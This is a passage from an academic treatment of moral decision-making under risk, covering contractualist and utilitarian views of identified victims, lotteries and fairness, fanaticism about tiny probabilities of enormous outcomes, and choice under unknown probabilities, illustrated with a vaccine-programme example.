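So judging by chances departs from utilitarianism only when some people know they face more danger than others. Fried thinks this seldom happens with bodily harm, because we usually lack such information or can't act on it. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* makes a similar complaint, that the approach works only for a few stylized cases rarely met outside philosophy. That seems too strong for vaccines, since doctors often learn that a side effect strikes mainly one age group or people with one allergy.

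A more serious problem is that the contractualist will accept a great many deaths to protect a few people. Suppose programme A left 400,000 of the million dead instead of 100. Each of the 20 named people would still lose a 60 percent chance of living if the minister chose C, while everyone else would lose only a 40 percent chance if she chose A, so the strongest individual objection would still be to C. The contractualist must therefore let 400,000 people die at random to avoid killing 20 named people, or even one.

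In Frick's own example, Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. Reducing the risk would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because each miner's claim is much weaker than his. With 1,000 other miners, reducing the risk would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that the theory "goes too far" and needs help from other principles, such as concern for the number of deaths. Rüger objects that this relies on utilitarianism whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, and that contractualists who judge by outcomes could do the same.

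### What a name changes

Suppose a laboratory has tested everyone for the gene that makes C's vaccine fatal and sealed the 20 names in a file. Until somebody opens it, each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being on the list, and a contractualist who judges by chances will approve C. Once the minister has read it, the same contractualist will forbid C. But the minister already knew that the file contained 20 names, and that they belonged to people with families and plans. She learns nothing from reading it about how many people will die or how much each of them will lose. On this view, a minister who wants C to remain permissible should destroy the file before anyone reads it.

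A utilitarian will say this is absurd, and that a death counts the same whether or not we know whose it is. Rüger, who is not a utilitarian, agrees that knowing who will die makes no difference. He describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25. Those boxes have thicker glass that will stop the bullets, but the splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists spare Zeta, because her objection is far stronger than anyone else's.

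If the boxes are opaque instead, nobody knows who is in the weak one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Shooting at the weak box gives each of them an expected 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52, so a contractualist who judges by chances must now let the villain kill someone to prevent 25 much smaller injuries. Rüger finds it incredible that making the boxes opaque could change the answer, and would spare the person in the weak box in both cases.

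The utilitarian also treats the two cases alike, but reaches the opposite verdict. Twenty-five losses of half a point come to 12.5, which is more than the 10 that Zeta would lose, so the utilitarian lets the villain shoot Zeta in plain view. Ignoring names therefore rules out judging by chances based on whatever evidence is available, but it doesn't establish utilitarianism, because one could still judge by the largest loss instead of the total.

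Fried traces the problem to the moment when contractualists ask for people's agreement. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a town lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm approves, but would not let the town forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian whenever five patients would die as a result. By then, she says, the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest. Fried replies that the pedestrian who refuses now is the same person who had good reason to agree earlier. Contractualists need an argument for heeding the later refusal, and Fried thinks they have mostly just assumed that it counts.

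Fried explains our attitude to known victims by the horror that an identified person's imminent death causes in the victim, the person who must cause or allow it, and everyone who watches. Parfit thought this explanation incomplete, since a great effort to rescue trapped miners also expresses a community's concern for all its members. A utilitarian can count the horror and the solidarity as effects. These effects may justify spending more on a rescue than the lives alone would, but they would hardly outweigh 80 extra deaths.

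Other contractualists have tried to specify when an unknown victim has a full objection. Steuwer's test is whether the victim's fate is already settled. If a gene determines who will die, the carriers face certain death even though nobody can identify them, and their objection has full weight. If the vaccine kills by a truly random process, nobody faces more than a 1 in 50,000 risk, and C is permissible. Opening the sealed file then changes nothing, which removes that puzzle. But the minister's duty would depend on whether a side effect is random at the level of physics, which may make no difference to anything she can find out. McCarthy points out that one-off events in complicated systems may have no reasonably definite objective probability.

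Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, considers risks whose victim may not exist. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at the person in front of you, or blow up a box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing somebody. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two. Zameska would blow up the box, because contractualists must justify themselves to actual people, and only the person facing the revolver certainly exists. Zameska admits that the view sometimes means sacrificing a hundred lives to spare one person a 1 in 6 chance of death, and that a critic could turn this into an argument against contractualism. The view doesn't help Carl, since everyone whom C might kill already exists.

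### Diamond's coin

Contractualists object to adding up people's losses. The economist Peter Diamond accepted adding them up but raised a different objection in a two-page comment on Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben are both dying and there is medicine for only one. A doctor can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin for it. One person lives and one dies either way, so the totals are equal, but the coin seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

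We can add a third prospect, in which a single toss decides whether both live or both die. The table compares it with the doctor's two options and uses the names from Harsanyi's proof for the two tosses.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected lives saved | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save Ann outright | Ann lives | Ann lives | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Split toss | Ann lives | Ben lives | 1 | 50% | 50% |
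| Joint toss | Both live | Both die | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Someone who goes by the expected sum ranks all three as equal. Someone who wants people to have equal chances ranks the two tosses above saving Ann outright, and is indifferent between the tosses. Someone who wants people to fare equally ranks the joint toss first, because it never leaves one dead and the other alive, and is indifferent between the other two. Someone who cares about both kinds of equality ranks the joint toss first, the split toss second and saving Ann outright last. A planner who is cautious about totals instead prefers the split toss to the joint toss, because the split toss guarantees a survivor.

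Each departure from indifference violates a condition of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Preferring the joint toss to the split toss violates ex ante Pareto, under which the two are equally good.

Diamond's preference violates the sure-thing principle. If the coin lands heads, the split toss has the same result as saving Ann outright. If it lands tails, Ben lives instead of Ann, which is equally good by universality. Since the split toss is as good as saving Ann whichever way the coin lands, the principle implies that it is also as good before the toss. Diamond accepted the principle for a person's own choices but not for society's, because he thought a society should care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself.

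Suppose the coin lands heads. The doctor can now give the medicine to Ann or toss again, which looks like the same choice she faced before. If a toss was fairer then, it should be fairer now and after every later toss, so she will never treat anyone. The natural answer is that Ben has had his chance. Rüger says something similar about two vaccines that are each useless for a different 1,000 children. If we choose one at random and then learn which children it will fail, switching to the other would only be an unnecessary "second lottery". But this answer makes the past matter, because Ben's death after losing a fair toss is then different from his death without one, although the same person dies.

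### Counting the unfairness

Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), uses that difference to defend Harsanyi. He argues that a person is treated unfairly if he gets no chance at something he has an equal claim to, and that the description of the outcome should include this unfairness. Suppose the unfairness is as bad as losing a tenth of a life. Saving Ann outright is then worth 0.9, because Ben dies and is also treated unfairly, while the split toss is worth 1 whichever way it lands. The doctor should therefore toss the coin, and she no longer violates the sure-thing principle, because heads and saving Ann outright now have different results. The unfairness harms Ben in particular, so it can be added to the sum with everything else.

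Critics reply that the theory becomes empty if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone's choices break a principle, because then no choices ever break it. For example, someone who makes the usual pair of choices in Allais's lotteries can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from winning nothing when no certain million was on offer. Her choices then obey the sure-thing principle.

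Broome accepts the danger and proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restores some content to the principle, but we have to decide whether fairness matters before we can apply it, so we can't use Harsanyi's conditions to show Diamond that fairness doesn't matter. Broome's proposal also creates a problem for the proof of the theorem. The proof assumes that we can combine people's outcomes freely, but nobody can bring about "Ben dies after losing a fair toss" for certain.

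Classical utilitarians have a further reason to hesitate over Broome's reply, which lets them keep adding up people's good but requires them to give up hedonism. As hedonists, they can't say that an unfairness nobody feels makes an outcome worse. If Ann and Ben are both unconscious and nobody will ever find out how the doctor chose, then on their view tossing a coin is no better than picking Ann.

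Utilitarians can still give ordinary reasons for tossing coins. A toss prevents doctors from favouring their friends, and people resent a loss less if they had the same chance as everyone else. These reasons are enough to justify a toss between Ann and Ben, since it doesn't lower expected welfare. They are also compatible with choosing C in the named version. Broome's theory is too, unless the unfairness to each of the 20 is as bad as losing four more lives.

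### Drawing lots against the greater number

When the groups differ in size, a lottery saves fewer lives on average than always saving the larger group. In Taurek's example, David needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He thought that five deaths were not a greater loss than one, because nobody loses more than one life.

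Other philosophers, including Ben Saunders, defend a lottery weighted by numbers. Each of the six people gets one ticket, and the doctor treats the group that holds the winning ticket. David's ticket is as likely to win as any other, but the other five are all treated if any one of them wins. The table compares these methods with giving the drug to the five.

| Method | Chance for each of the five | David's chance | Expected lives saved |
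|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 4.3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

A lottery loses more lives on average as the groups grow. If a ministry can save either 900 people or a different 100, a coin toss saves 500 on average and a weighted lottery saves 820. The weighted lottery gives the 100 people a 1 in 10 chance, but it saves 80 fewer people on average than choosing the 900.

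Whether David can complain about losing his chance again depends on when we ask him. Fried observes that people will answer differently before and after they learn which group they are in. If the six had agreed on a rule before they fell ill, when each was equally likely to be the one who needed the whole supply, saving the greater number would have given each of them an 83 percent chance of living. The weighted lottery would have given them 72 percent and the coin 50 percent. All six, including David, would have chosen to save the greater number.

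This argument doesn't reach people who know all along that they will be in the smaller group. Somebody born with a rare disease will lose every time a ministry funds the treatment that saves more lives, and can't regard the rule as a bet that went badly. A lottery would give that person a real chance of treatment. Broome thinks a lottery partly satisfies claims that we cannot meet in full, but he allows that fairness can give way when too much good would be lost. A utilitarian will ask the lottery's defenders how many more deaths they would accept to give everyone a fair chance. Taurek would refuse the question, because it assumes that deaths can be added together.

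## Handling tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Utilitarians put no upper limit on total pleasure, so a large enough number of lives can make up for almost any improbability. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people for certain or spend the money on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion people, most of whom would have to live in the future. The project's expected value is ten trillion divided by a billion, or 10,000 lives, which is ten times that of the certain rescue. A utilitarian who goes by expected value must therefore choose the project and let the 1,000 die, even though the project will almost certainly save nobody.

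Philosophers call the view behind this verdict fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. This follows from ranking options by expected value when the sum of well-being has no upper limit. The gamble's expected value is ε × V, which is more than v whenever V is greater than v/ε, and an unlimited sum can always be that large. In the government's choice, any prize above a trillion lives is large enough.

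Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor, and cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. The study is a good reason to distrust people who treat 1 percent as zero, but a weaker reason to give weight to a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

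### Two games that break the formula

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, 2ⁿ lives are saved, so the game saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Maximising expected value means choosing one play of the game over the 900 lives that programme A saves for certain, although the game has only a 1 in 512 chance of saving more than 900. If there were only eight billion people to save, the game's expected value would be about 34 lives, so the rest of its value comes from prizes larger than the present population of the world.

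The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, uses the same coin, but the prize is 2ⁿ/n and alternates between gains and losses. The player gains 2, loses 2, gains 8/3, loses 4, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2), about 0.69. If we instead take two losses after each gain, the sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which still includes every term exactly once but approaches about 0.35. Because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, we can reach any total by choosing a suitable order. The expected value formula doesn't specify an order for adding the outcomes, so the game has no expected value, and the formula can't rank it above or below doing nothing.

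### Expected value and the far future

It is tempting to ignore such games because nobody will ever offer one. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argues that we face something equally troublesome in every choice we make. The argument assumes universality, summing and expected value, and goes as follows:

1. Pick a date so distant that our evidence tells us nothing specific about what happens afterwards. It would be overconfident to give zero probability to some form of life surviving until then.
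2. Suppose that life then consists of isolated clusters, such as civilizations in different galaxies that the expansion of the universe has carried out of each other's reach. Each cluster has some chance per year of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another.
3. The value in a year is roughly proportional to the number of clusters. If the two chances are equal, the clusters will all die out sooner or later, but their expected number stays the same for ever. Added up over endless years, the expected number of cluster-years is infinite.
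4. Life in the clusters might be good on average, or it might be miserable. So there is an infinite expected good and an infinite expected harm, and the sum of the two is undefined.
5. If we mix this prospect with any other, the mixture also has no expected value, however small the chance of the troublesome part.

Wilkinson uses a simpler distribution with the same features, the Aquila game, where the total value v has probability density a / (b + |v|√|v|) for positive constants a and b. The chance of exceeding a large total only halves when that total quadruples, so larger outcomes contribute more and more to the expected-value sum.

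If this is right, programme A is no better than letting all 1,000 people die, because neither option has an expected value to compare. The formula also cannot rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when choosing either leads to exactly the same prospects.

Clusters may be unable to multiply for ever, or some disaster could strike them all at once. Wilkinson replies that we aren't certain of either, and that any remaining doubt is enough for the problem to persist. It also persists if future lives will probably be good, since a lopsided version of the game still has infinite sums on both sides.

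I think the second step is the weakest. The cosmic expansion that isolates distant galaxies also limits how many of them anyone from Earth could reach, so founding clusters endlessly would require more exotic physics. Wilkinson mentions creating new universes as a live possibility. The argument then depends heavily on the last step, in which a speculation with almost no probability makes the formula useless.

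### A stronger rule

Wilkinson proposes to keep expected value wherever it exists and to extend it to cases where it doesn't. Imagine an option's possible outcomes in a row from worst to best, each taking up a stretch of a line from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. Write q(P) for the value we find at point P on the line. The ordinary expected value is the area under q from 0 to 1. If that area is undefined, cut off the same small fraction ε at each end, measure the area that remains, and see what it approaches as ε shrinks:

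invariant value = limit, as ε → 0, of ∫ q(P) dP from ε to 1 − ε

The Aquila game is symmetric around zero, so its two halves cancel at every stage, which makes it worth 0. To compare two options, we apply the same procedure to the difference between them at each point. Identical options are then equally good, and saving a child today is better than not saving her if the far future looks the same either way.

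Some earlier extensions cannot do all of this. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory also matches outcomes point by point, but it doesn't use the cuts, so it can't rank options that change the chance that life survives. Kenny Easwaran's 2008 rule uses the average result over many repetitions, but in the Aquila game that average never converges. Christopher Meacham's 2019 theory, which combines Colyvan's approach with a later rule of Easwaran's, can compare all of these options too.

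Wilkinson defends cutting equal amounts from both ends, which may look arbitrary, by arguing that no other way of cutting values every symmetric gamble at its midpoint. A more serious problem is that the rule violates independence, the condition that mixing the same third prospect into two options should not change which is better. Independence is one of the foundations of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi based his aggregation theorem.

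The rule also makes fanaticism more extreme. If lives in the far future are good on balance, any increase in the probability of reaching it, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, is better than saving any finite number of lives now. If they are miserable on balance, the same increase is worse than any finite loss. Every decision that affects survival would depend on which of these is true, and we may have no idea.

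### Symmetry and infinite numbers

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) starts from principles for ranking prospects rather than from a formula. Adding the same amount to every outcome of two prospects, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, should not change which prospect is better. Turning every gain into an equal loss, and vice versa, should reverse the ranking. Goodsell combines these symmetries with standard assumptions, including independence and stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance says that one prospect is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of exceeding each level of value, and a higher chance of exceeding some level.

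Together these principles settle surprisingly many cases. Take a St Petersburg game that pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The running total of its expected value alternates forever between −1 and 0. After a first toss of tails, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. Suppose the original game were better than −½ for certain. Then this multiplied game would be worse than 1, and the original would be worse than a coin toss between −2 and 1, which is worth −½, a contradiction. Assuming that the game is worse than −½ leads to a similar contradiction, so it must be worth exactly −½.

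Adding a continuity assumption to the principles makes the Pasadena game worth exactly ln 2. Goodsell also proves that the principles are consistent with each other. They satisfy independence and, like Wilkinson's rule, value a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. They are fanatical, since they rank the St Petersburg game above every finite prize.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) gives infinite totals different sizes by using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. Ord writes ω for the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. An endless future with two units of well-being a day is then twice as good as one with one unit a day, whereas in ordinary arithmetic both totals are infinite and neither is larger. The St Petersburg game is worth about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth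 half as much as playing for certain.

This clearly improves on treating all infinities as equal, but the order of adding still matters. Ord adds the St Petersburg prizes by size, and would get ω instead if he added them toss by toss. Some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, can be infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on an arbitrary choice in how we construct the numbers. Ord acknowledges both problems and accepts that the theory is fanatical. He argues that economists and philosophers should stop changing their values, by discounting later happiness or capping utility, just to avoid infinities.

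### Ceilings, thresholds and caution

The choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of saving many more involves only finite numbers, so better methods for calculating with infinity don't affect it. A utilitarian who would save the 1,000 however many lives the gamble could save has to give up maximizing expected value. The table shows how many lives the gamble would have to offer for different rules to favor it, with each rule applied to the number of lives saved.

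| Rule | Prize that makes one chance in a billion better than 1,000 certain lives |
|---|---|
| Expected value | More than 10¹² lives |
| Expected square root | More than 10²¹ lives |
| Buchak's theory with squared probabilities | More than 10²¹ lives |
| Ceiling on value | No number is enough |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | No number is enough |

Under these forms of risk aversion, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can still be better than a sure good, but the payoff must be larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Buchak's theory is fanatical whenever utility is unbounded and the weight given to a probability always increases with that probability.

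Risk aversion does help with the far future, because the Aquila game has a well-defined expected utility if utility flattens quickly enough for very large gains and losses. Wilkinson illustrates this with a square root, but that isn't quite flat enough, because the separate sums for gains and losses still grow without limit, though very slowly. A cube root works. But flattening the curve for losses leads people to gamble with disasters. Someone who uses the cube root would choose a 50% chance of 8,000 deaths over 2,000 certain deaths.

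A ceiling on value rules out fanaticism. Suppose saving N lives has a value of N ÷ (N + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 99 million people for certain is then worth 0.99, so it is better than a 99 percent chance of saving any number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every ceiling leads to a case like this.

For a utilitarian, the ceiling must also apply to the whole total, including every good life ever lived. On the same curve, saving a million people for certain is better than a 60 percent chance of saving four million if there are no other lives in the total (0.5 against 0.48). If we add 100 million good lives in the distant past, the gamble becomes better. Wilkinson uses a version of the Egyptology Objection, which is that a minister would have to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whom to rescue.

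Ignoring tiny chances is closer to what people do. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends it by arguing that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a usable rule must tolerate small errors, such as treating a very small chance as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so if we may ignore any chance below one in a million, we may also ignore chances slightly above it, and so on up to certainty.

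Which chances fall below a threshold also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If a lottery with two million tickets is certain to save one ticket-holder, each holder's chance is one in two million. Ignoring every chance below one in a million would then mean ignoring a certain rescue. Small risks also add up. If eight billion people each ignore a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a disaster, we should expect about eight disasters.

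Bradley Monton also defends thresholds, arguing that each of us lives only once and makes too few choices to expect an extreme long shot to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their long shots will succeed. This is a good reply when the chance is one in a billion, but when it is one in 10¹⁰⁰, all the choices humans ever make will probably be too few.

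### Why it is hard to reject fanaticism

Almost everyone would prefer a 99 percent chance of saving a billion lives to saving 1,000 for certain. The next gamble offers about a 98 percent chance of saving a billion times as many, and the sequence continues, with each step reducing the chance by 1 percent of its previous value and vastly increasing the number saved. After 2,062 steps, the chance is below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

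In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories give up any certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, so at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. Non-transitive theories allow a chain of improvements to end in an option that is no better than the one it started from.

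Wilkinson shows that timidity causes problems even if it begins only where the chances are already minute, while admitting that some people will find it easier to believe than fanaticism. Suppose no one-in-a-billion gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but some such gamble is better than curing one headache for certain. If we multiply both the headache relief and the gamble's prize by the same large number, until the relief is worth as much as 1,000 lives, the gamble is no longer better, even though we changed only the scale. Suppose instead that no such gamble is better than curing even one headache. Then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that saving a trillion people at the lower probability is no better than curing one headache at the higher.

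Ex ante Pareto also supports the long shot. Suppose all ten trillion people are in danger, and the government can either save 1,000 of them at random or take the one-in-a-billion chance of saving everybody. Each person's chance of survival is one in ten billion under the first option and one in a billion under the second. The long shot is better for everyone, so by ex ante Pareto it is better overall. The conclusion also holds when the 1,000 are particular people, because universality implies that it doesn't matter which people the government saves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this argument. I find it the most persuasive one for a utilitarian, because it uses a principle that already counts in favour of programme B.

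Even people who reject expected value may have to take some long shots, because they are uncertain about the rest of the world. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy curve, which resembles a bell curve with much fatter tails, and there is an even chance that the total lies within a trillion lives of its median. Near the median, a certain gain of 1,000 lives raises the chance of passing a given total by about 3 in ten billion, while the long shot raises it by about 5 in ten billion. The long shot also gives a higher chance of passing every other total, so it stochastically dominates the certain gain. An ordinary bell curve doesn't have this effect, because its tails are too thin.

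Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and that archaeologists could remove it. Until they finish digging, someone who rejects fanaticism has to choose the long shot, even though she knows that, whatever they find, she will no longer think it better.

### What it costs to accept fanaticism

Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have shown that fanatics are inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose you hold a ticket for the St Petersburg game, and you may exchange it at any time for a new ticket by giving up one life. Before the coin lands, you have no reason to exchange. But any prize you win will be finite, and the new ticket is worth more than any finite prize, so you will exchange whatever happens. You can foresee that you will end up with a ticket and one life fewer, when you could have kept the first ticket and lost nothing. You would even give something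 up to avoid learning what the first ticket had won.

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. I think the arguments show only that every rule for tiny chances has some strange implications. Ord suggests that the remedy may be to limit what morality can demand, so that taking the long shot would be better but choosing the smaller, surer good would be permissible. Classical utilitarians can't adopt this, because in their theory the right act is always the best one. They can decline to blame a minister who saves the 1,000 people, and they can question the probability she was given. Nobody has observed enough similar projects to tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the project has an expected value of only 10 lives.

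## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

When a virus is new, a government may have to choose without the kind of evidence that supports the 0.92 figure for programme B. In the spring of 2009, a strain of H1N1 influenza with a previously unseen combination of genes caused a pandemic. The British government could spend £1.2 billion, about 1 percent of that year's health budget, on enough vaccine and antiviral medicine for the whole population, or spend much less on a limited supply. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve 2018) opens with this decision.

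Suppose B's vaccine is just as new, and experts can say only that its chance of working lies between 0.85 and 0.97. Programme B then saves between 850 and 970 people on average, while A still saves 900 for certain. The minister has no single probability to put into the expected value formula.

### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by counting equally likely cases, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share of them will, so he can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record, because hardly any past decision resembles this one closely enough. He can only form an estimate and decide how far to trust it. Knight called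 the manufacturer's situation "uncertainty". Economists now also call it ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty.

### Ellsberg's urn with lives at stake

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a test of whether this distinction affects people's choices. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and people bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

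Suppose a laboratory has 90 vials of virus. Thirty hold a red strain and the other 60 hold a black or a yellow strain, but nobody knows how many hold each. One vial, equally likely to be any of the 90, has leaked and infected 900 people. They will all die unless they get a drug that works against their strain, and there is time to make only one drug. The table shows how many people each drug saves in two separate choices.

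| Choice | Drug | Red strain | Black strain | Yellow strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works on red | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Works on black | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | Works on red and yellow | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | Works on black and yellow | 0 | 900 | 900 |

In Ellsberg's bets, people usually prefer red in choice 1, and black and yellow in choice 2. Each time they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 in choice 1 and 2/3 in choice 2.

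No single probability b for the black strain fits this pattern. Someone who prefers the red drug in choice 1 must think that b is less than 1/3. In choice 2, the drug for red and yellow works unless the strain is black, so its chance of working is 1 − b. Someone who prefers the drug for black and yellow, which has a 2/3 chance of working, must think that 1 − b is less than 2/3, and therefore that b is more than 1/3.

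The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because within each choice both drugs do equally well against the yellow strain. The usual choices in Allais's lotteries violate that principle too. Buchak's theory can explain those choices with ordinary probabilities, but it can't explain Ellsberg's pattern. Each drug saves either everyone or nobody, so anyone with one probability for each strain, however cautious, will choose the drug that is more likely to work.

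### Choosing for other people

Most experiments on Ellsberg's problem concern people's own money, while a minister chooses for others. Xu, Xu and Tucker (2018), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in the Loss Domain*, had 236 participants in New Zealand earn 20 New Zealand dollars each. They then chose between two bags of balloons, knowing the mix of colours in only one, and a balloon of the wrong colour cost 15 dollars. About half chose for themselves and half for someone else.

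When the known bag carried a 50 percent chance of loss, 38 percent of those choosing for themselves and 41 percent of those choosing for someone else took the unknown bag. When the known chance was 10 percent, 42 percent took the unknown bag for themselves and 29 percent for someone else. Neither gap was statistically significant. Further choices gave some evidence that people were more cautious for others when losses were unlikely. To avoid the unknown bag, they would accept a known risk of 13.2 percent for someone else and 11.5 percent for themselves. Overall, the researchers found no systematic difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. However, Levati and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, found that taking responsibility for other people's payoffs tends to make people more averse to unknown chances.

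How people respond to unknown probabilities may depend on how many people their choice affects. *PPE Research Group Explores Other-Regarding Preferences Under Ambiguity* (Kellogg Center for Philosophy, Politics, and Economics, 2020) describes an experiment with 287 participants at Virginia Tech. Participants tended to avoid unknown probabilities when choosing for themselves or for one other person. When choosing for several others, they tended to accept more ambiguity if it fell evenly on everyone, rather than expose some people to more risk than others.

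Attema et al. (2018) found that when the outcomes were years of health, people treated known and unknown probabilities alike for gains, but were more pessimistic about losses when the probabilities were unknown.

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 policymakers who took part in the 2015 climate negotiations in Paris and found that they generally avoided options with unknown probabilities. The researchers also offered an urn whose contents depended on a coin toss, to see whether the policymakers were just bad at combining probabilities. Some were, but this did not explain their aversion to unknown probabilities.

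People may avoid the unknown bet partly out of sensible suspicion. In most experiments somebody knows what is in the urn, and it is unwise to bet against a person who knows more than you do. When Chen removed that difference in knowledge in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, people preferred the unknown bet. The minister is not betting against a better-informed person, so this reason for caution doesn't apply.

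People sometimes prefer ambiguity. *Ambiguity aversion*, a review of sixty years of research, describes an experiment in which most people turned down a known 25 percent chance of winning in favor of an urn with 5 winning balls, 55 losing balls and 40 that could be either. People also tend to choose the ambiguous option when they face moderately likely losses.

### Five rules for the vaccine example

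Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases like the minister's. These rules lead to different choices when B's chance of working is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.97.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle probability (0.91) | 900 lives | 910 lives | B |
| Worst case | 900 lives | 850 lives | A |
| Mixture, 60 percent worst and 40 percent best | 900 lives | 898 lives | A |
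| Least regret | At most 70 lives lost | At most 50 lives lost | B |
| Permissive rule | Better if the chance is below 0.9 | Better if it is above 0.9 | Either |

The worst-case rule is maximin applied to expected values. The minister works out how many lives each programme would save on average at every probability in the range, then compares their lowest figures. If the range ran from 0 to 1, B's lowest figure would be zero and the rule would be as cautious as ordinary maximin.

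Many people find it excessive to look only at the worst case. An alternative is to average the worst and best cases, with weight w on the worst. B then scores 850w + 970(1 − w), or 970 − 120w. This is more than A's 900 when w is less than 70/120, so the minister switches to A once w exceeds about 58 percent. The evidence does not determine what w should be.

Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. If the minister chooses A and the chance is really 0.97, her regret is 70 lives on average. If she chooses B and the chance is really 0.85, her regret is 50 lives on average.

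The drawback of least regret is that an option nobody would take can change the choice between the others. Suppose an antiviral drug would save 960 people if B's chance is 0.85, and steadily fewer as that chance rises, down to 800 at 0.97. The drug's greatest possible regret is 170 lives, so the minister won't order it. But adding the drug raises B's greatest possible regret to 110 lives, because the drug would save far more people than B if B's chance is 0.85. A's greatest possible regret is still 70, so the minister must change from B to A.

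The economist Truman Bewley proposed the permissive rule, which forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. It permits both programmes here, and would still permit both if A saved 860 or 960 people.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule will make the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. In choice 1, the drug for black might save nobody, while the drug with known chances saves 300 people on average. In choice 2, the drug for red and yellow might save as few as 300 on average, while the drug with known chances saves 600. A rule that weighs the best and worst cases together leads to the same choices if the worst case gets more than half the weight. Giving black the middle probability of 1/3 makes the two drugs in each choice equally good, and so does the rule of least regret.

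### The case for one probability

If it is always possible to settle on one probability, a utilitarian who ranks options by expected value needs only the first row of the table. In 1926 Ramsey described how to measure a belief without any records. Suppose we ask the minister whether she would rather have 1,000 lives depend on B's vaccine or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 90 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the vaccine, we offer 91 red balls, then 92, until she has no preference. The share of red balls is then her probability that the vaccine will work. Ramsey also argued that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

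In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions, including the sure-thing principle, chooses as if maximizing expected utility with one probability for each event. On this view, Knight's manufacturer has a probability, as the champagne maker does, and is merely less confident in it.

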